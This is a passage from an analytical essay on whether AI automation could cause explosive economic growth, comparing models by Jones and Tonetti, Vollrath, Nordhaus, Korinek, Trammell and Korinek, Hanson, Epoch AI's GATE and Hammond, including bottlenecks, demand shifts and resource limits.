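In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the rate in the first scenario, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The strength of the feedback is 2.06, so the feedback exponent B is 1.06. The simple growth equation with that exponent reaches infinity in 23 years, but the full model takes about 40 because weak links slow growth until machines have taken over nearly all of them. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth doesn't explode and eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

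In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output, which delays the large gains. For example, a computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

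Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses. The forecast is higher because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. This disagreement is about AI rather than economics, so someone who accepts an elasticity of 0.3 can still expect explosive growth if they think machines will soon be able to rewire an old building or help a patient with dementia through a confused night, two of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti think people may keep doing for decades.

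*Data-Driven Automation* also assumes that tasks depend on each other, but reaches a more optimistic result. In its model, machines improve at the next task to be automated about as quickly as at the tasks they already do. Automation then spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's cost disease, and machines' share of income rises. The assumption about improvement is plausible for similar tasks, but less so for tasks as different as processing invoices and wiring a building, where practice at one doesn't teach an AI system to do the other.

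Delays in putting AI to use could slow growth further. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, cites data-centre permits and the time firms need to reorganise. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power, from the 1890s to the 1940s.

### Bottlenecks before the Industrial Revolution

Farming economies also had tasks that depended on each other. A village needed people to thresh grain and mend tools as well as to plough. Such bottlenecks need not have stopped growth from accelerating, because the input that multiplied was people, and people could do all of these tasks. Slow tasks hold an economy back only if the growing input can do some tasks but not others. In the two-task example, doubling the population doubles both a and b, so output doubles however low the elasticity is.

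Land was the exception, a largely fixed factor that held growth back. If land had accounted for a third of output and the elasticity of substitution between land and labour had been 0.5, output could never have exceeded three times its starting level without better technology or new fields, however many people there were. Kremer estimates that the population rose about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500. So part of what people invented and built must have gone into making land more plentiful or more productive, by clearing forests, breeding crops and irrigating dry fields.

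The comparison with AI is therefore closest under full automation. AI systems that can do every task resemble a growing population of farmers, with energy and minerals in place of land. Systems that can do only half the tasks have no counterpart in the old loop, so the past century is a better guide to them. Machines multiplied in that period while people hardly did, and growth was steady.

### Spending moves to slow products

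Dietrich Vollrath, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks the slow part of the economy could limit growth even if machines could do everything, because of what people choose to buy. When refrigerators became cheap, families spent the money they saved on holidays, surgery and classes rather than more refrigerators, and productivity rises slowly in those services. Overall productivity growth is an average weighted by how much people spend on each product. If productivity doubles every year in one product and never changes in another, and people want some of both, spending shifts to the second and average growth falls towards zero.

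Vollrath accepts that the economy would grow at about 20% a year if AI raised productivity that fast even in the slowest product, and that an entirely new kind of product could attract spending for a while. But he doubts that AI can do much for a massage or an exercise class, and he doesn't want dinner at a restaurant with his wife to be more efficient. He expects some businesses to advertise that they do things slowly and by hand. A slow task in production disappears once a machine can do it, but a customer who wants a human cook will still want one when robots can cook.

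Vollrath puts the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity but close to zero for output, even if AI could replace people in every task. The estimates differ partly because people might use higher productivity to work less. He imagines a 21-year-old whose pay rises by 10% a year because productivity rises by 30%. By the age of 35 she earns about four times as much as she did at 21, and she may retire, work 15 hours a week or take every other year off. If people cut back on work and capital quickly enough, output might not rise at all.

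But leisure can offset explosive productivity growth only for a limited time. To cancel productivity growth of 30% a year, labour and capital together would have to fall by 23% every year. If hours fell at that pace, a 40-hour week would shrink to three hours within a decade. Davidson also replied that people could work less without reducing output if machines did the work for them. Vollrath agreed that this could happen eventually, though he thought it unlikely within 50 to 100 years. He added that people might then choose to have fewer machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants.

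Davidson's other two replies concern demand. First, the average income in the world is about a sixth of the American average, so world output could rise sixfold before everyone lived as Americans do now. Second, some people already have 10 to 1,000 times the average American income. Vollrath accepted the first point but not the second, because the very rich buy things like suits from hand-spun yarn, which take a great deal of labour by design, rather than thousands of refrigerators. But at 30% growth a year, output would rise sixfold in under seven years, while Davidson's central estimate is that explosive growth would last more than ten. Bringing everyone to ten times the American average would take about 16 years.

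His point about military power is stronger. Countries that compete for influence want more weapons than their rivals, so they may spend more on weapons as these become cheaper to produce. Vollrath conceded this, and also agreed that people might never have enough health and could keep building robots without end if the robots did medical research. In both cases, spending would move towards the fast-growing part of the economy.

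In the end Vollrath was sure that productivity would reach a maximum, but he was open to that maximum being 100 or even 1,000 times today's level. This is hard to reconcile with a near-zero chance of explosive growth. A thousandfold rise would allow 26 years of growth at 30% a year, unless people took most of the gain as free time. His argument gives good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but it doesn't show that this will happen before growth becomes explosive.

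*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives some evidence of how strong the effect of demand has been, using American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services between 1929 and 2012. Those whose prices fell fastest came to make up a slightly smaller share of total spending, as Vollrath would expect, but this shift lowered overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect would be larger if AI widened the gap between products whose prices fall quickly and the rest, but Nordhaus also found that spending on information technology had risen as its price fell.

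Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, argues that slow growth in total output is compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy and with much higher living standards. In the two-task example, output doubles before growth stops, and it can quadruple if people move to the remaining work.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus also asked whether economic data showed an acceleration on its way, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. In his model, people can combine labour with "information capital" such as computers and software, and the elasticity between them is above 1. As information capital gets cheaper, it makes up more and more of the economy, and because the economy can produce it, growth speeds up. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.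 He derived several signs that should appear in advance and checked them against American data up to about 2015:

| Sign | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, since estimates were close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | No |
| Rising share of income for capital | Yes, but about a century from the threshold |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
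| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but more than a century from the threshold |
| Unmeasured gains from computers that show up in other industries | No |

The threshold is a capital share of 80%, where growth in his simulation passes 20% a year. He extended the trend since 2000 and expected the share to reach 80% around 2100.

Jones and Tonetti give newer figures for three of these signs. In their data, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2120. Most of the elasticity estimates they cite are well below 1, and computers' share of income has fallen since 2000. By Nordhaus's criteria, the evidence for an approaching acceleration looks slightly weaker than it did in 2017, although the two sources measure capital's share differently.

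The tests would miss a sudden change, though, because they only measure whether machines are gradually replacing people at a given elasticity. In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, growth can also explode with an elasticity below 1, once machines can do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, an economy that will one day automate everything and one in which people always keep 3% of tasks follow practically the same path for 75 years, so economists could not distinguish them in that time using data on total output and income. Tracking directly which tasks machines can do would be more informative.

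### Whose output counts

In his review, Korinek asks what is supposed to grow. Gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, measures production for people. It includes what people consume and the capital goods that firms build, such as data centres. But statisticians treat most of what an AI system uses while it runs, such as electricity and maintenance, as intermediate goods, which are used up in making something else, and don't add them to GDP separately.

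Korinek imagines two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil and other simple goods, and their technology hardly changes. The AIs sell advanced services, and their technology doubles every year. But those services are only a small part of what the humans consume, and energy gets more expensive as the AIs use more of it. Human GDP therefore rises modestly, while a GDP that the AIs calculated for themselves would almost double every year. Korinek thinks this could go on indefinitely, and one of his central expectations is that AI takes off while human GDP more or less stagnates. Human living standards might fall if AI made scarce resources too expensive.

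Suppose the AI island starts with an economy 1% the size of the human one and doubles every year, while the human economy grows by 3% a year. Growth of the combined economy passes 30% in the seventh year, and after ten years the total is more than eleven times its initial size. Measured growth stays at 3% throughout if statisticians count only the human island. Both measures are valid, though the combined one requires some way to price the services that AIs provide to one another.

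Davidson's claim is about GWP, so rapid progress on the AI island alone would not confirm it. But the islands misrepresent an economy in which people own the machines. If companies used AI to build more chip factories, robots and power stations, statisticians would count these as investment, and GWP could grow explosively even while people's consumption rose slowly. For GWP to stagnate, most of what AI systems produced would have to be used up by the systems themselves or never sold. GWP can also miss benefits to people. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life might matter more than anything AI does for total output.

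National accounts also treat human and digital workers differently. In a farming economy, the bread that workers ate was part of final output, so a population that doubled at the same standard of living also doubled output in the historical series. The electricity that keeps a digital worker running is an intermediate good, so if a workforce of AI systems doubled, GWP would rise only by the value of the new chips and of whatever the additional workers produced for people or for investment. The same growth in the number of workers could therefore raise measured output much less than it did in the past.

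## Fast growth that does not keep accelerating

If machines could do every task, including building more machines, an economy could grow very fast without any new inventions. Returns would be constant, with output proportional to the number of machines, as in the fully automated economy of Aghion and colleagues. Trammell and Korinek also start with this case. With unchanged technology and an allowance for wear, the growth rate is

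growth rate = s · A − d

As before, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and A is the yearly output of one unit of machines, or the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. The share of machines that wears out each year is d. None of these three numbers depends on the size of the economy, so B is zero and growth is steady.

With wear of 5% a year, a typical figure for buildings and equipment, growth would be:

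| Yearly output per dollar of machines (A) | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 1% | 7% |
| $0.50 | 5% | 15% |
| $1.00 | 15% | 35% |
| $1.75 | 30% | 65% |

The first row uses the ratio of output to capital in the United States in 2019. If machines did all the work but produced no more per dollar of capital than that, growth would be slower than it is today. For the economy to grow 30% a year at ordinary saving rates, a machine would have to produce output worth its own price in about seven months.

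If technology keeps improving at a steady pace, A keeps rising and growth accelerates without limit, although output never becomes infinite. If A instead doubled from 1 to 2 and then stopped rising, growth at a 20% saving rate would increase from 15% to 35% and stay there.

Growth would slow if people saved less as they got richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that on standard assumptions, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Returns on investment keep rising, which gives people a growing reason to postpone consumption. The acceleration would stop only if the value people place on additional consumption fell quickly enough as they got richer.

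### A scarce resource and a steady rate

A fixed resource can turn this acceleration into steady growth. If a constant share f of income goes to natural resources and technology improves at a constant rate g, long-run growth is g/f. Aghion and colleagues give the same formula for income per person, counting everything except machines as fixed. About a third of income goes to machines today, so f is about two-thirds, and a 1% improvement in technology each year produces growth of about 1.5%. If machines did all the work and 5% of income went to resources, the same progress would produce growth of 20%.

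But the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. Suppose it saves 20%, loses 5% of its machines a year and starts with A at 0.5. Growth is then about 6% at first, 9% after 50 years, 13% after a century and 17% after two centuries. People would see growth keep rising for many generations, even though the model's long-run growth rate is steady.

Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines can build machines unaided but people still help make consumer goods. If machines receive a third of the income in consumer industries and their number grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year indefinitely, and workers keep their share of income. This result requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between people and machines in those industries. If the elasticity is lower, the supply of workers eventually limits consumption. They set the case aside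 because it depends so heavily on that one value.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson, whose growth modes came from extrapolating history, also modeled how machine workers would affect growth. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he calculated that they would raise growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, doubling output every 18 months.

Output in the model depends on labour, computers and all other capital. A 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.25%, in computers by 0.02%, and in other capital by 0.5%. Increasing all three by 1% raises output by only 0.77%, because Hanson wanted conservative results and assumed diminishing returns to rule out accelerating growth. He also assumed that, whatever happens in the rest of the economy, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.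 Capital never wears out and is productive as soon as someone pays for it.

The growth rate is then

growth rate = (g + h · n + m · p) / (1 − k − m)

where g is the improvement in general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, about 35% a year with continuous compounding. The effects of human labour, computers and other capital on output are h, m and k. At first, computers cost too much to replace people, so h is 0.25 and m is 0.02. The top of the fraction is 2.1% and the bottom is 0.48, which gives 4.3%. Once computers are cheap enough to replace people, investors buy as many machine workers as pay for themselves. The 0.25 moves from people to computers, the top rises to 10.4%, the bottom falls to 0.23, and growth is 45%.

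Most of this increase comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the automated economy would grow by 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3%, the same rate as before automation. With the 30% yearly gain in cost-effectiveness that Epoch AI estimates for recent AI chips, growth would be about 35%. If people always did some jobs, leaving human labour with an effect of 0.05, growth would be 31%.

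The change need not be sudden. In a version where computers take over one type of job after another, Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. This assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the last of those jobs as in the first, and that output per person grows by 22% a year over that period.

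The rate stays at 45% because Hanson fixed the pace of technological progress in advance. In another variant, technology improves as people gain experience in production, and he set the numbers so that this economy also doubles every 16 years before automation. Reducing the effect of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating. Moving a hundredth of the production process from people to machines is therefore enough to make steady growth explosive. The main model shows how far growth could jump if progress in computing did not depend on the size of the economy, but whether it does is disputed.

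### Four outcomes

The September 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review covers these cases and several others. They differ in the long run as follows:

| Long-run outcome | An economy that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Higher output, but no lasting rise in growth | Machines do all the work, but they need a fixed resource that nothing can replace, and technology stands still |
| A higher steady growth rate | Machines do all the work with unchanged technology, or technology improves steadily and resources keep a constant share of income |
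| A growth rate that rises without limit | Machines do all the work, technology improves steadily, and no resource is fixed |
| Infinite output in finite time | Machines also do the research, and progress responds strongly enough to the amount of research |

Automating a fixed set of tasks also belongs in the first row, since it gives growth only a temporary boost.

The third and fourth outcomes are both super-exponential, but they lead to very different forecasts. For example, suppose two economies both start out growing 10% a year. In one, the growth rate itself rises by 2% a year, so it takes 55 years to reach 30%. In the other, growth is hyperbolic with a B of 0.5, so the growth rate reaches 30% after 13 years and output becomes infinite after 20.

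Trammell and Korinek don't say how likely each outcome is. They are fairly confident that automating production would greatly raise growth, and much less sure about what automating research alone would do.

### What GATE simulates

The models so far are simple enough to solve by hand. *GATE* is a computer simulation that also tracks spending on chips, research into better hardware and software, and ordinary capital. The more computing power AI companies can use for training, the more tasks AI takes over. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in each area to maximize the value of people's present and future consumption.

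*GATE* assumes that investing quickly is expensive. If machines and buildings grow by a fraction x a year before subtracting wear, each unit costs 1 + a · x/2 times the normal price, where a is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double its capital without serious trouble. If a is five years, a value chosen purely for illustration, the economy in the first table that grows by 30% would grow by 17% instead. Making machines four times as productive would then raise growth to about 52%, compared with 135% without these costs. The costs reduce growth more when it would otherwise be faster, which weakens any acceleration.

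As AI takes over more tasks, labour becomes something the economy can accumulate, and growth in *GATE* approaches the constant-returns case. This is partly because the model holds technology outside AI fixed and lets users cap the efficiency of chips and software. The model therefore can't show whether automated research across the whole economy would keep growth accelerating. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that progress in other technologies would make growth faster. The model also assumes that AI can replace workers without additional equipment such as robots, which could lead it to overstate growth.

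The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that the default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. With growth still around 3% in 2026, that looks very unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a more cautious version, in which investors are uncertain about AI and overlook some of the benefits of research, and displaced workers can't easily change jobs. World output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. Some of that 12% is presumably a one-off gain from newly automated tasks. Epoch AI considers the model's numbers much less reliable than its general patterns.

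In comments that Epoch AI published, one reviewer praises *GATE* but criticises it for treating the relationship between people and AI as fixed. The model uses a single constant for how easily one task can make up for another, but an AI system that does routine work for an expert today may supervise or replace the expert later. The reviewer thinks that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if this constant changed over time. That is a serious problem for the years of partial automation, when the remaining human tasks limit growth, but less so for the final growth rate, because *GATE* assumes that AI will eventually do every task.

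The same reviewer asks what would happen if the exponential progress in software were the early part of an S-shaped curve. In a constant-returns economy, growth would then rise while software improved and level off when the improvement stopped.

### Whether steady growth needs a coincidence

Davidson objected to Romer's model because steady growth in it requires a β of exactly zero. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on equally delicate assumptions. Growth dies out if returns to machines are slightly below constant, and output goes to infinity if they are slightly above.

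Hammond is right about the constant-returns formula when technology does not change. But the forecasts he criticises also include research, and in them growth accelerates over a wide range of values. Hammond himself reports that Erdil and Besiroglu find hyperbolic growth whenever accumulable inputs account for more than 68% of output. If machines did all the work and resources received 5% of income, accumulable inputs would account for 95%, well above that threshold.

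Hammond's objection to the 68% itself is stronger. That figure relies on an estimate, based on human researchers, that the return to research (the ratio of λ to β) is about 0.32. He expects this return to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. It would have to fall to 0.05, less than a sixth of the estimate, to stop growth from accelerating in the automated economy. The return could fall that far if copies of the same AI model duplicate each other's work, but he gives no evidence that it would.

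Hammond also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that technology has improved by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, with rare jumps after inventions such as electricity. On this view, AI would make the yearly amount larger. In an automated economy where resources earn 5% of income, improving technology by 1% a year gives long-run growth of about 20%. But once technology had doubled, the same yearly improvement would be only 0.5%, and growth would be heading toward 10%. Hammond expects a series of S-shaped surges that end in a higher steady rate, and he struggles to imagine growth ever staying at 30%.

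Davidson's objection is sound if growth has to stay constant forever, but it is much weaker over any period that people plan for. Suppose an economy grows by 10% a year and B is between −0.05 and 0.05. After output has risen tenfold, which takes about 23 years, growth is still between 9% and 11%. Growth is therefore steady for practical purposes across a range of values of B, and rejecting an exact zero is not yet a reason to expect 30% growth. The case for acceleration needs evidence that B is well above zero, such as the 0.85 that the modern estimates imply for an automated economy.

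It seems better to judge a theory by whether its conditions are plausible and fit the evidence, as Korinek does, than by whether they are exact. Romer's model does badly on this test because the number of researchers has risen enormously while growth has not. The same data can't rule out that β is zero and additional researchers contribute almost nothing, but in that case multiplying AI researchers would contribute little too.

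### Markets that keep growth steady

Economists have also proposed reasons why markets might keep growth steady even if no parameter happens to have the right value. Hammond quotes the economist Steven Bond-Smith, who credits a 2006 paper by Christopher Laincz and Pietro Peretto with showing that adding researchers does not necessarily speed up growth.

The mechanism depends on the number of products. Suppose 100 firms each make one product and employ ten researchers. If the number of researchers doubled and the number of firms stayed the same, every product would improve faster. But a larger economy also attracts new firms. If another 100 enter, each firm has ten researchers again, and products improve no faster than before. In Hammond's example, people who have had enough pizza switch to hamburgers, and an idea for making better pizza doesn't necessarily help with hamburgers.

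This is a good explanation of steady growth because profits give firms a reason to enter, but it requires the number of products to grow as fast as the number of researchers. If doubling the researchers brought only 80% more products, each product would have 11% more researchers after every doubling, and progress would speed up again. Entry increases the number of products, but it's not clear why it should add exactly enough to keep the number of researchers per product constant.

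Even if Peretto's mechanism works perfectly, it keeps only technology growth constant. Output also grows at a steady rate as long as people do most of the work. If machines could replace them and no resource was fixed, steady technological progress would lead to the third outcome in the table, a growth rate that rises without limit. So a mechanism that explains the twentieth century well might not keep output growth steady after full automation.

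Trammell and Korinek discuss another market force. A firm profits from an invention only until a competitor makes a better version. If inventions arrived faster and faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, and firms would stop paying for research. They cite a model in which automating part of research lowers growth. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes a similar effect, in which investors who expect an unusually profitable project race to be first and use up most of the extra return. A new technology therefore speeds up growth only if it improves the worst project that anyone still invests in, which means improving almost every kind of capital. AI that could do all human work might meet that condition, but AI that was good only at programming would not. Governments could also pay for research that no longer earned firms a profit.

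### How long acceleration could last

Physical limits rule out both infinite output and endless steady growth. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If energy use rose in line with output, an economy growing by 3% a year would be using all of that sunlight after about 290 years. At 30% a year, it would take about 32 years.

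An accelerating economy that approaches such a limit follows an S-shaped path, with output rising faster and faster before it levels off. A small change to the hyperbolic equation illustrates this:

growth rate = 3% · Y^0.55 · (1 − Y/M)

Output Y starts at 1, and M is the highest level it can reach. Roodman estimated the exponent from world history. The last term stays close to 1 while output is small, then falls to zero as output approaches M.

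| Limit on output (M) | Highest growth rate | Time with growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 14% | none |
| 1,000 times today's | 49% | 5.6 years |
| 10,000 times today's | about 170% | 6.5 years |

With a hundredfold limit, growth never becomes explosive because the economy starts to slow down first. Raising the limit from thousandfold to ten-thousandfold adds less than a year of explosive growth, because an unlimited economy on this curve would take only six years to go from 30% growth to infinite output.

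None of these economies would meet the definition behind Davidson's odds, which requires explosive growth to last more than ten years. An economy whose growth jumped to 30% a year and stayed there could grow for 26 years before reaching a thousand times its present size. A higher steady rate could therefore sustain explosive growth for much longer than continuous acceleration could. Acceleration could also last longer if it were weaker. With an exponent of 0.3, growth would take 11 years to go from 30% to infinity, but starting from 3%, output would have to rise about two-thousandfold before growth reached 30%.

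These calculations assume a particular limit and a particular way of slowing down. Trammell and Korinek describe how a shortage of resources could have this effect. If natural resources became harder to replace as everything else multiplied, their share of income would rise, and with λ/β at one third, growth would stop accelerating by the time the share reached a third. (It could stop earlier, because the rising share itself makes additional machines less useful.)

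How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else. If it is 0.5, the resource share rises from 5% to a third when output per unit of resources has grown about sevenfold. If it is 0.8, output per unit of resources has to grow about two-thousandfold. Technology that gets more use out of each tonne of copper or unit of energy postpones both points, and Trammell and Korinek suspect that only such technology has kept the resource share low so far.

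They also report that estimates of this elasticity are often well below 1 over short periods and considerably higher over long ones, presumably because people need time to redesign products and rebuild factories. An economy that doubled every 20 years would leave time for this, but one that doubled every two years might be limited to the low short-run elasticity. In that case, an economy whose growth accelerated rapidly would reach resource limits at a smaller size than one whose growth accelerated slowly.
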